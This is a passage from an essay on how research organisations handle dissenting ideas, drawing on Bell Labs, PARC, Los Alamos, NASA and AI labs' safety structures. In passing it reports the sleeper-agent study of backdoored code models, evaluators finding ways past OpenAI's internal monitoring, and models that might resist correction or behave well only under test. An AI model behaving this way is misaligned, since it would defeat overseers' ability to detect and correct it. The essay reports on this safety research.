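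AT&T repeatedly refused to work with Paul Baran, according to KUNC's *Architect of the Internet Paul Baran Dies at 84* (2011). Computerwoche's *Paul Baran, Internet and packet switching pioneer, is mourned* reports that Vint Cerf, another network pioneer and a friend of Baran's, recalled the company saying the idea wouldn't work. The National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2012) describes resistance from supporters of conventional circuit switching, the method that holds a path open.

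This case is closer to intellectual monoculture than Hickman's. AT&T's engineers knew more about networks than anyone else, but nearly all of that knowledge came from one kind of network. It prepared them to judge a better switch, but not necessarily a proposal to do without open circuits. AT&T had also invested enormously in the old kind of equipment, so it is hard to say how much of the resistance was honest disbelief. The accounts come mostly from obituaries and from friends of the man who turned out to be right. They leave out AT&T's technical case, and there may have been one, given the computers of the early 1960s.

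AT&T's refusal was only part of the reason Baran's network was never built. In 1966 Baran himself decided against building it, according to the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Paul Baran* (1990). He had little faith in the defense agency that would have run the project, and a botched network could have discredited the idea.

The idea survived because it didn't depend on one person or one company. Leonard Kleinrock studied the mathematics of such networks in his doctoral research, and Donald Davies pursued similar ideas at a British government laboratory, where he coined the name "packet switching". The US Defense Department paid for the Arpanet, which began operating in 1969. Even if AT&T's engineers all thought alike, they couldn't stop packet switching, because other people had money and computers.

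### Starkweather's laser printer

Xerox made its fortune from copiers that projected an image of a page onto a light-sensitive drum. Gary Starkweather joined its engineering operation in Webster, New York, in the 1960s and realized that a laser could draw on the drum instead. At first he wanted to improve a kind of fax machine. Then he saw that he could drop the scanner and use a computer to create the page.

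In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Gary Starkweather* (2010), Starkweather says his department manager at Xerox thought the laser was a harebrained idea and refused to pay for parts. He built early versions from a bent piece of aluminum and an oatmeal can. Another Xerox lab quietly lent him a technician a couple of days a week, and the two worked behind a curtain. When he told his manager about the computer printer, the manager threatened to lay off Starkweather's staff unless he stopped.

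Xerox expected its researchers at Webster to spend 15 or 20 percent of their time on their own ideas, but this allowance didn't provide equipment such as a laser or protect a technician's job. Starkweather was free to have the idea but not to develop it openly. The young Anthropic employee whose manager told him to work on his own projects after hours had much the same limited freedom.

Xerox was then setting up the Palo Alto Research Center, or PARC, in California, far from its copier business. Starkweather talked his way into presenting his work there, but his manager forbade him to transfer. Starkweather appealed to a vice president, George White, and threatened to take the printer to another company. White approved the transfer. Starkweather moved in January 1971 and built the first working laser printer that year, in less than nine months, according to The New York Times.

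Xerox's managers still had to decide to sell the laser printer. IEEE Spectrum reports that in 1972 the company declined to bid on a contract for five of them because it might have lost $150,000. Xerox launched the 9700 laser printer in 1977, and it brought in more than $1 billion a year, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Gary Starkweather Invented a Laser Printer at Xerox* (2020). IEEE Spectrum judged that profits from the laser printer repaid everything Xerox spent on PARC in its first ten years.

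Most of the best details come from Starkweather, who was recalling them about forty years later. His account makes his manager look very bad and doesn't include the manager's side. Jack Goldman, the Xerox research chief who founded PARC, remembered less of a fight over the move. In his version, White told him that nobody in Rochester (the city next to Webster) would listen to Starkweather and suggested taking him to Palo Alto. In both accounts, managers committed to copiers had no use for the printer, and it survived because Xerox had a second laboratory with different managers.

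The laser printer also survived because of luck. Starkweather's laser gave off red light, but most Xerox drums responded to blue. While he was still in New York, he helped fix a design fault in an unrelated copier, and the fix was a more sensitive drum that also responded to red. Xerox put that copier into production, so he had a machine to build his printer on. He called it a miracle. A company that relies on such luck to correct its mistakes will miss many useful inventions.

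The laser printer had to beat two rival projects inside Xerox before the company chose it. Its inventor, Gary Starkweather, suggested that all three print the same five documents. One was a sheet of graph paper, which he knew would defeat a rival that drew with a cathode-ray tube. When an interviewer asked whether it was wrong for a contestant to choose the test, Starkweather replied that a useful printer ought to print everything. That is fair, but he also admitted that he had picked a test he knew his printer could pass. His choice shows that dissenters can slant an evaluation as easily as managers can.

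### PARC had a bet too

PARC needed a printer like Starkweather's. Its researchers were planning a personal computer whose screen could show any pattern of dots, and they had no way to print what was on it. PARC's support for a project that was a dissenting one in Webster therefore doesn't show that PARC was simply more open-minded.

Richard Shoup joined PARC around the time it opened and by 1973 had built SuperPaint, a computer system that let an artist paint on a television screen with 256 colors. He designed most of the hardware and wrote most of the software. PARC had no rule against such a project, since managers didn't assign projects. Researchers recruited each other, and support for a project depended on how many people its founder could persuade to join. They called this "Tom Sawyering", after the boy who got his friends to paint a fence for him.

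Shoup found few people to help with the project. In 1974 Alvy Ray Smith, a computer scientist who also painted, came to show what the system could do. PARC had no job for him, so it hired him on a purchase order, the way it bought equipment. Smith told IEEE Spectrum that most people who walked through the color lab stopped to look at the screen, and that he couldn't understand why some never did.

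His contract ended in January 1975. When he argued that color was the future, his managers told him going with black and white was a corporate decision. IEEE Spectrum mentions another possible reason, that a television program had used SuperPaint without Xerox's permission. Shoup stayed, with support from Alan Kay's group, and his system illustrated NASA's missions to Venus and Saturn. He left in 1979 to start a company. Xerox and Shoup later won an Emmy for the work.

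PARC's vision of the future office had room for Starkweather's work but very little for Shoup's and Smith's. Shoup was able to start his project and continue it for years, but the vision kept it from growing. Even without a boss who says no, a research group can neglect an idea if each person would rather join another project.

In 1975, an office equipment company could reasonably have put its money into black and white, though Smith obviously thought Xerox was wrong about color. The memory for one full-color television picture filled three large racks and cost over a million dollars in 1999 money, and the black-and-white laser printer did very well. The decision looks shortsighted mainly because we know how cheap memory became.

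Smith went looking for another machine. He and the artist David DiFrancesco drove to the University of Utah, which was about to get one but wouldn't let them use it. Someone there told them about Alexander Schure, the wealthy head of the New York Institute of Technology, who had ordered one too. By April 1975 Smith was working for him. Smith and Ed Catmull, who ran Schure's laboratory, later founded Pixar, which in 1995 released the first fully computer-animated feature film.

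This worked out well for everyone except Xerox, but it depended on a second machine being for sale. Smith kept his knowledge when he left PARC but lost access to its equipment. Safety researchers who leave a frontier lab also lose access to its best models, which are much harder to replace.

PARC may also have suffered because few researchers left in the 1970s, so there was little room for newcomers with new ideas. Kay said of such closed systems that "No biological organism can live in its own waste products." Many of the leading researchers left from 1980 on. IEEE Spectrum found several reasons, including ordinary career moves, a feeling that they had finished what they came to do and, for some, frustration that Xerox wasn't selling their inventions. Their departure made room for new people at PARC and got its ideas to the public faster.

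### Implosion at Los Alamos

Los Alamos is the closest of these laboratories to a mission-driven AI lab. Its scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and they did not know how much time they had. The weapon they built killed tens of thousands of people in a day, so praising how they organized the work does not settle whether they should have done it.

The laboratory concentrated first on a gun that would fire one piece of nuclear material into another. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, explains that engineers had long experience with guns and expected the design to work with both candidate materials, uranium and plutonium. They put most of their effort into the plutonium version because, if it worked, they could make a uranium gun with minor changes.

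The alternative was implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a core of nuclear material from all sides. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer was its main advocate at Los Alamos in 1943, when several colleagues thought it was hopeless. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, gave him a small group to pursue it as a second priority. Its work counts as a serious attempt at an alternative because it had staff, explosives and a director who might act on the results. In the autumn of 1943, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested improvements that made implosion look more promising.

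Los Alamos got its first plutonium from a research machine in Berkeley. In April 1944 it received its first samples from a nuclear reactor, which the United States would need to make plutonium in quantity. Atoms in these samples split spontaneously five times as often as those in the Berkeley plutonium. In a gun-type plutonium bomb, the reaction would therefore begin before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. Researchers kept measuring until July and got the same result, which meant the gun design could not work with plutonium.

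The Los Alamos scientists had tested a small sample from one source and relied on it when planning for material from another. The parallel with AI safety is uncomfortably close, because a safety method that works on a small research model might fail on the much larger model a company wants to sell. The scientists found their mistake because they tested the real material as soon as they could get any, and because the test produced a number that nobody could dispute for long.

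Oppenheimer reorganized the whole laboratory around implosion in two weeks. Lenfle quotes a July 1944 letter in which Oppenheimer asked that, for a month, the staff be able to restart work on the plutonium gun without losing more than a month, in case the bad news was wrong. The person who keeps an unpopular idea alive is not always the right one to lead hundreds of people working on it, and by then Oppenheimer had replaced Neddermeyer as head of the implosion work with George Kistiakowsky, an explosives expert.

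The Army's uranium program had a similar rescue. The project's leaders had discarded a method called thermal diffusion, but Philip Abelson kept working on it for the Navy. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it to enrich the uranium slightly before passing it to the other plants. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant. Eventually three processes that had started as competitors worked in sequence. Lenfle's main point is that managers of parallel projects can do more than pick a winner. They can move people between projects, combine the results, or bring back an idea they had rejected, though only if somebody has kept working on it.

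The claim about central bets therefore fails for the choice of methods at Los Alamos. Groves and Oppenheimer favored the gun design but still funded its rival. They could do this because the government gave them almost unlimited money and they cared more about time than cost. They also had no attachment to the gun design and wanted any bomb that worked, whereas a company that sells one product has customers, factories and careers tied to it.

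Without implosion, the United States would probably still have had one bomb in the summer of 1945, because the uranium gun worked. That bomb was dropped on Hiroshima three days before a plutonium bomb was dropped on Nagasaki. The huge plutonium plants, however, would have had nothing to supply. Some versions of the story overstate the role of implosion by suggesting that it rescued the entire project.

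The claim is better supported if the bet is the mission itself. Los Alamos explored several ways to build a bomb, and even supported long-term work on a hydrogen bomb that nobody expected to finish during the war. But very few people there worked on whether the bomb was still necessary. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because of the German threat, left in late 1944 after concluding that Germany wasn't building one. Almost everyone else kept working, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. A mission-driven AI lab could likewise pursue a dozen safety methods without anyone seriously asking whether the next model should be built.

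### Hindsight and the projects nobody remembers

All of these ideas worked, which is a serious problem for arguments from famous cases. We have heard of Starkweather, whose obituary ran in The New York Times, because laser printers are everywhere. If he had believed just as stubbornly in a useless machine, we would not have heard of him.

Suppose a large laboratory turned down 200 projects over several decades, and 10 of them would have succeeded. Historians later write about 8 of those 10 and only 4 of the 190 that would have failed. A reader of the histories would think that two thirds of the rejected projects were good. The true figure is 5 percent, so the laboratory's managers may have been excellent at judging which projects to reject.

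PARC also had failures, though people tell those stories less often. A system called Polos divided office tasks among 12 small computers, whereas the Alto, PARC's personal computer, gave each person a complete machine. By the time Polos was working, Altos were spreading through the building, and PARC shut Polos down. Another team tried to build a fax machine that could recognize printed text. It would have needed tens of thousands of chips, and PARC dropped the project in 1975.

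Neither project was a complete waste. Polos's computers later connected other Xerox divisions to PARC's network, and Lynn Conway's frustration with the fax machine led her to help invent a much simpler way to design chips. But these, too, are failures that people remember because something good came of them.

Lenfle chose the Manhattan Project because it was already the standard example of parallel research, so it can show how such a strategy works but not how often it does. The Baran and Starkweather stories have a further problem, which is that most of them come from the winners. Hickman's story is better in one respect, because Clark found the evidence in an archive. A random sample of notebooks from similar archives would be more useful than another ten stories like these, because a historian could count how many abandoned projects anyone would now want back.

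Hindsight makes the famous rejections a bad guide to how often managers are wrong, but it doesn't cast much doubt on why particular managers acted as they did. AT&T did worry about telephone calls, and that would have been just as strong a reason to reject many other inventions that we know nothing about.

### What these labs did by concentrating

Admirers of eccentric inventors usually understate the case for focus. Bell Labs could work on the transistor because the telephone network needed something better than vacuum tubes and mechanical switches, and AT&T was willing to pay for years of work on it. Los Alamos kept implosion research going with a small group, but making implosion work took the whole laboratory, so keeping three equal programs going after July 1944 would have been absurd.

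At PARC, a shared vision made separate inventions more valuable. Its researchers began building the Alto in November 1972, and the prototype was running by April 1973. They connected Altos with a network called Ethernet and printed from them on Starkweather's laser printer. Starkweather had the same idea in Webster, but a laser printer is not much use without a computer that can send it pages, and his colleagues in Palo Alto were building both the computer and the network.

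The wider history of corporate research also suggests that big, concentrated laboratories had advantages. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2020), by the economist Ashish Arora and colleagues, describes how, over about three decades, American universities came to concentrate on research and large companies on development. It argues that this division of labor has slowed the conversion of science into useful products. It also argues that small firms and university licensing offices can't fully replace the old corporate laboratories, which brought many disciplines together on the scale that hard technical problems required.

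Their subject is economic growth, so they don't establish how many good ideas corporate laboratories turned away. But their argument suggests that something is lost when dissenters have to go elsewhere. Smith needed a patron willing to spend a million dollars on computers. A safety researcher whose idea requires chip designers, security engineers and a frontier model may find that only a handful of companies have all of them. That makes those companies more useful, but it also means that a refusal from one of them does more harm.

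### How far the analogy goes

The industrial cases resemble AI labs most closely when one organization controls something a researcher can't work without. Baran needed telephone lines, Smith needed a frame buffer (the memory that holds a picture), and a safety researcher may need a frontier model and the chips to run it. In each case a manager can stop the work without winning an argument about it. Microsoft's closing of its AI Frontiers group is a recent case similar to Starkweather's, except that John Langford had no equivalent of PARC to move to.

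AI labs have less money to spare for work with no obvious use than AT&T and Xerox did. AT&T had a protected income and Xerox's copiers were in very high demand, so neither company had to choose between research and staying in business. AI labs compete hard with one another and spend enormous sums on computation. Bell Labs' generosity is therefore a poor guide to how generous AI labs will be. But a steady income wouldn't guarantee freedom for research that threatened the main product, since AT&T suppressed Hickman's recorder even though the company was rich and secure.

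A bigger difference is that most of these decisions were about products. When AT&T rejected the answering machine, the harm to customers was missed calls. When a lab neglects a safety problem, the harm may fall on people who never bought anything from it, and no rival makes a fortune by pointing out the mistake. Customers also can't compare a safe model with one that only behaves well during tests as easily as they could compare two laser printers.

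For safety, it is also not enough for one organization to have the right idea. Once the New York Institute of Technology hired Smith, work on computer graphics could continue there, whatever Xerox thought of it. But if one AI lab discovers a safeguard against a dangerous failure, its own models may be safer, while a rival that ignores the discovery can still cause the disaster. Variety among companies therefore helps much more with missed products than with missed dangers.

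The speed of correction differed enormously, even in these few cases:

| Idea | Setback | Recovery | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic answering machine | AT&T stops the research in the 1930s | On sale in the US in 1953 | Two decades |
| Packet switching | AT&T refuses to help in the early 1960s | Arpanet begins operating in 1969 | Several years |
| Laser printer | Manager rejects it in 1969 | Starkweather moves to PARC in January 1971 | Up to two years |
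| Color graphics | Smith's contract ends in January 1975 | He starts work in New York in April 1975 | Three months |
| Plutonium bomb | Gun design fails in July 1944 | Implosion test succeeds in July 1945 | One year |

The dates measure different things. Finding Smith a new job, for instance, was much quicker than finding a market for color graphics. In every case, though, the people who had been wrong lost only time or money, and the better idea was still useful when it arrived. Los Alamos needed a year to recover even with a working back-up group, a determined director and the resources of the US government. An AI lab might have less than a year between discovering that a safeguard fails and needing a replacement, especially if AI is helping to build the next model. If the failure first appears in a model that millions of people already use, or that has begun to resist correction, the lab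 may have no chance to reorganize.

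## Structures that keep dissenting research alive

When the plutonium gun failed, Los Alamos had an alternative because Oppenheimer had been paying a small group to work on one. Starkweather's laser printer survived because Xerox happened to have a second laboratory for him to move to. An AI lab that would rather not depend on a farsighted director or on luck can set up something more permanent. Companies and governments have tried everything from anonymous complaint forms to entire rival laboratories, and five tests help to compare them:

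1. *Budget.* Does the dissenting agenda have money and staff that its opponents can't withdraw halfway through a project?
2. *Access.* Can its researchers use the models and computation that their experiments need?
3. *Publication.* Can they publish a result that the lab dislikes?
4. *Influence.* Do the people who decide what to train and release have to consider the result and answer it?
5. *Continuity.* Will the arrangement outlast the leaders who set it up?

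Passing only one or two of these tests doesn't help much. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a co-founder in charge and a public promise of computing power, but it never received what was promised and was disbanded after its leaders left. Publication matters even though a lab can act on a secret result, because a safeguard that only one lab knows about doesn't protect anyone from other labs' models.

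### Reserved computation and separate teams

Reserving time for researchers is the cheapest option, but a free day each week is of little use to someone whose experiment needs a thousand chips, so an AI lab would also have to reserve computing power.

The reserve for dissenting research need not take a large share of a lab's computation. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on computation and gives 5 percent of it to safety, a tenth of that safety share would give dissenting agendas $50 million a year. That is half a percent of the lab's computation, and more than LawZero had when it launched. The reserve should be a share of what the lab uses each year, because a share of what it owned when it made the promise will soon be trivial.

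If the head of safety approves every project that uses the reserve, the computation will go to ideas that the head of safety already likes. The Health Research Council of New Zealand avoided this problem in its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional medical research. Reviewers decide only whether a proposal is sound enough to fund, and the council chooses by lottery among those that pass. A lab that did this would support some bad ideas, but the reserve would take up only half a percent of its computation.

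A separate team with its own leader protects people as well as projects, because a manager who needs help with next month's release can't simply borrow them. The leader's own boss can still close the team, so a three-year budget that only the board could cancel would help. Being separate also means the team has to duplicate tools that others in the lab already have, and colleagues who never meet its members may ignore its results.

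### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A lab could instead assign someone to argue against its plans. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this idea in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). In small groups discussing a problem, one member argued against the majority. In some groups, this person sincerely held the minority view. In others, the person was playing devil's advocate. Some of these groups knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some did not know the advocate's real view.

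Sincere dissenters prompted more and better thinking than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate. Even an advocate known to believe the assigned position was less effective, so the role itself seems to weaken the argument. Perhaps people relax when they know someone has been told to object. A companion experiment suggested that listening to a devil's advocate even led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

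These were short discussions in a psychology laboratory, but safety researchers can also run experiments. If a critic finds a way to get past a lab's monitoring system, the attack works whether or not the critic is sincere. Assigned critics are therefore good for testing claims that an experiment can settle, but poor for challenging forecasts about systems that don't exist yet, because listeners can judge those challenges by little except the argument and how seriously they take the person making it.

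Sincere dissent isn't always useful either. In *Minority Dissent and Team Innovation* (2001), Carsten De Dreu and Michael West measured how often members of workplace teams disagreed with the majority and how far everyone took part in decisions. Teams with more dissent produced more innovations, but only where participation was high. The studies were correlational, so successful teams may simply have become more relaxed about disagreement. Still, the result supports the fourth test. A lab that hires dissenters but keeps them out of the meetings where it allocates computation may not benefit from their arguments.

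Anthropic has tried to make criticism a permanent job. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger announced a team to look for ways the company's own alignment methods and evaluations could fail. People who join such a team have presumably chosen the work, so their criticism is probably more sincere than that of someone assigned the role of critic at a meeting. Around the same time, he and his colleagues published a study of "sleeper agents", models they had trained to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. An official critic can therefore start a line of research. But this team's job was to attack methods for making language models safe, and its members could do that well for years without asking whether some other kind of AI would be safer.

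### A guaranteed reply

Dissent channels give everyone a way to object. The US State Department set one up in 1971, during the Vietnam War. A diplomat can send the department's leaders a message disagreeing with policy, and they must reply and may not punish the sender. In April 1971, the American consul in Dhaka, Archer Blood, forwarded a message from his staff protesting their government's silence over mass killings in what was then East Pakistan. The policy did not change, and Washington soon recalled Blood from his post.

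A dissent channel costs almost nothing and may catch a serious mistake, but it gives the dissenter no budget or compute, and leaders can point to it as proof that they listen. An AI lab could get more from one if it had to state in every reply what evidence would change the decision and who would collect it. Some objections would then lead to experiments. The lab would have to limit how many objections it answered this way, or a few determined employees could delay every release.

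### Livermore and cross-review

The US government went much further in 1952, when it opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence had pressed for it, and Teller in particular thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. Few dissenters have had as much protection as Livermore, which had federal money, its own designers and powerful supporters in Washington. Secrecy kept it from publishing openly, but competing for the military's orders gave it a direct way to influence decisions.

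Livermore looked like a waste at first. Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, two months after Livermore opened, so Teller's complaint that Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly was already out of date. Livermore's first two nuclear tests, in 1953, both fizzled, and the first left part of its test tower standing. A project that had to justify itself by early results would have ended there, but Livermore went on to design the compact warhead for the Polaris submarine missile.

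Teller wanted more powerful weapons sooner, so his laboratory is an awkward model for safety research. The rivalry between the two laboratories produced better designs and probably more weapons, since each had a reason to promote its next design. A second AI lab can have the same effect. Anthropic's split from OpenAI widened the range of safety methods, but it also gave both companies a reason to hurry.

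The later relationship between the two laboratories is more relevant. In 1992 the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing, and weapons designers lost the one check that could plainly prove them wrong. Each laboratory now judges every year whether the weapons it is responsible for still work, and experts from the other review its reasoning. The reviewers know enough to spot mistakes, and their careers don't depend on the people they are reviewing. *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a National Research Council report, found the peer review healthy but recommended that the laboratories compete again at designing and building prototypes. That seems right, because reviewers who never build anything may gradually lose the skill they need to review well.

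AI labs have tried a small version of cross-review. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Such an exchange can find faults that a developer's own tests miss, but it is much less likely to find faults that both companies overlook because they expect the same kind of AI. It is also harder to expand than cross-review between the nuclear labs. Los Alamos and Livermore had the same owner, whereas a full review of Claude's training would reveal Anthropic's secrets to the competitor best able to use them.

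### NASA's technical authority

The reviewers at Livermore and Los Alamos can criticize but can't stop anything. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, the investigators decided that NASA needed engineers who could say no. Foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage but never got them, and they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

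The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and rule on every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. An equivalent body at an AI lab might block a model's deployment until someone had tested a particular assumption.

NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named engineers for particular systems. After Michael Griffin became administrator in 2005, the agency kept the idea but rebuilt the system around the engineering departments at its regional centers, which was not what the board had in mind. The change put the authority closer to people who knew the hardware, but also closer to the managers whose schedules it might disrupt.

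In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because more foam might come loose. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, though one safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right. Both officials had objected openly, Griffin had to give his reasons, and everyone knew he was responsible for the choice. Dissenters who don't run the organization can't expect much more influence than that.

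A veto protects requirements already written, so it doesn't help with a danger nobody has studied. NASA also created an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 that can run its own tests, and a lab would need something similar to supply the authority with evidence. Such an authority slows decisions. For NASA that meant late launches, but an AI company would worry that a rival without one would get ahead.

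### Grants, non-profits and access for academics

Outside funding can support research that no lab's managers would choose. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million and backers including Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. It offered grants of up to £1 million, as well as computing power for some projects. The call for proposals covered complexity theory, economic theory and cognitive science as well as more familiar topics, so the project probably added more variety to research than the same money would have inside a lab.

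Small non-profits can change what labs do when their ideas are cheap to try. Redwood Research in Berkeley did much of the early work on AI control using OpenAI models available to any paying customer, and Google DeepMind later made control one of its two lines of defense. Redwood could influence Google from outside because it could show results on the kind of model Google was building. A group proposing a completely different kind of AI can't do this on the same budget.

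Academics usually have only a customer's access too, which rules out most research that looks inside a model or retrains it. Models with downloadable weights are the main exception. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR evaluations. Twelve were partnerships with developers, and the other three, done without any company's involvement, were all of Chinese models with downloadable weights. No company can revoke researchers' access to published weights, but criminals can use them too, so publishing weights is a risky way to protect dissent as models become more capable.

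Outside funding also takes time, which may be workable for academics but too slow for AI safety. A group that relies on a few like-minded donors is as dependent on their views as it would be on those of a lab's leaders.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving externally funded evaluators access inside the company. These embedded evaluators would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the processes that train them. They would have the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had desks and equipment there by October. Anthropic's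 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Amodei's description is mainly about checking what the company does. Evaluators who could do only that would catch broken promises but miss any danger Anthropic had never promised to address. METR's practice is broader. It has published its own questions about whether developers might lose control of their AI, covering alignment, control and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

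METR can also disagree with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models as of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information in certain categories, and it decides what belongs in them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic's aim is respectable, but other researchers can't check METR's reasoning or use the hidden evidence to develop a rival explanation.

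METR appears free to choose its own questions about loss of control, while Anthropic decides how much of the evidence everyone else sees. Developing a different safety method is outside the evaluators' job as Amodei defined it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly test. As a result, evaluators who check a company against its own plan will also take on the plan's assumptions.

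Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. It also accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth a lot of money. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

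METR's funding helps answer some of these objections. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. METR's *Updates* report that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it can hire. The last objection is the most serious, because an evaluator who could lose access has a reason to soften criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, which would largely answer this objection. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support such evaluators.

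Even a fully independent METR would share much of the labs' outlook. Its staff think AI will probably be able to do most of what people can do, and they study whether humanity might lose control of it. They are well suited to looking for that danger but less likely to notice, say, a slow growth in emotional dependence on chatbots. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If every lab relies on the same evaluator, anything its staff overlook could go unnoticed across the industry. A second evaluator with different worries would add more variety than doubling METR would, though evaluations would be somewhat less consistent. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face has pointed out that results are hard to compare when evaluators use different methods.

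### How the structures compare

| Structure | Budget | Access | Publication | Influence | Continuity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved computation | Small | Yes | Lab must approve | Weak | Weak | Some bad ideas get funded |
| Separate team | While its sponsor stays | Yes, if the computation arrives | Lab must approve | Partial | Weak | Duplicated work, isolation |
| Dissent channel | No | No | No | A reply | Partial | Token dissent |
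| Assigned critics | Staff only | Yes | Lab must approve | Partial | Weak | Token dissent |
| Rival lab with cross-review | Yes | Yes | Restricted | Strong | Strong | Duplication, leaks, racing |
| Technical authority | Yes | Yes | Restricted | A veto | Partial | Slower decisions |
| Grants and non-profits | For the length of the grant | Usually a customer's | Yes | Weak | Doesn't depend on the lab | Slow results, duplicated work |
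| Embedded evaluators | From donors | Broad but revocable | Yes, with redactions | Mostly through publicity | Weak unless law requires it | Leaks |

None of these structures passes every test, but some would work well together. A government could pay a university team for four years to pursue an agenda that the labs reject, and require the labs to give the team the access that METR now has at Anthropic. The team would then have a budget and models that no single executive could take away. It would still need someone inside the lab with the authority to make the lab respond, and it would add more people who could leak the model's weights. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on the conditions under which variety helps, especially on whether the new agenda would fail for different reasons from the old ones.

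### The leverage of scarce researchers

Employees can also put pressure on a company without any formal structure. The best AI researchers are so scarce that companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how they have used that position. After some of them publicly attacked a political group that favors the AI industry, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called off a further $25 million donation to it. Staff also say they helped turn OpenAI from resisting regulation toward supporting some of it, including a California auditing bill. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

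It is hard to know how much the researchers contributed to this change. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company based its policy on what it saw in its own technology. Executives were also facing a political backlash and a series of safety incidents, and might have made the change anyway. The staff who take credit for it also have an obvious interest in doing so.

More than 1,000 employees backed a petition called "pacing the frontier", and Amodei adopted the phrase for his September essay. The petition probably made it easier for him to call for a slowdown, and worried employees could see how many colleagues agreed with them. But its demand was about speed, so people who wanted more interpretability research and people who thought interpretability was a waste of time could both sign it, which is one reason so many did. A petition for a particular dissenting research agenda would attract far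 fewer names.

This kind of leverage also belongs mostly to people whose skills rival companies want. Management will listen to a researcher who knows how to train the company's next model, but it won't worry if someone who works on the theory of agents threatens to resign. Staff power is therefore likely to change policies that concern a company's most valuable employees, but it helps an unpopular line of research much less.

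### Three dismissals and the limits of whistleblower law

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that all three had been posting regularly about AI safety and that the case involved work with an outside evaluation organization. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) says they belonged to the safety team and had allegedly shared confidential information with the outside group. OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed the breach and that the three had broken "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

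Nothing made public shows whether OpenAI would have treated three quieter employees the same way. A company with dangerous models does need to enforce its rules on secrecy, and outside evaluation would be impossible if nobody could be trusted with confidential material. But other employees can't see the evidence either, and some may conclude that talking to outsiders about safety hurts their careers. An authorized way to talk to outsiders reduces this problem. Later that month, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had access to OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new ways to get past it.

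Whistleblower law protects some people who speak up. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids large developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires them to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. As signed, the law covers staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and it protects reports to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. A pretraining researcher might not qualify, and a safety researcher who took the same concern to a private evaluator might not be protected either.

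Whistleblower laws aren't designed to give dissenting researchers a budget, so even a perfect one would leave a large gap. Suppose a researcher believes that her lab is neglecting the dangers of many AI systems interacting. She has seen no crime and no imminent disaster, only a list of projects that she thinks is badly chosen. If she complains, the law might at best save her job. She would still have no staff or computation to work on the problem, and it would be just as neglected as before.

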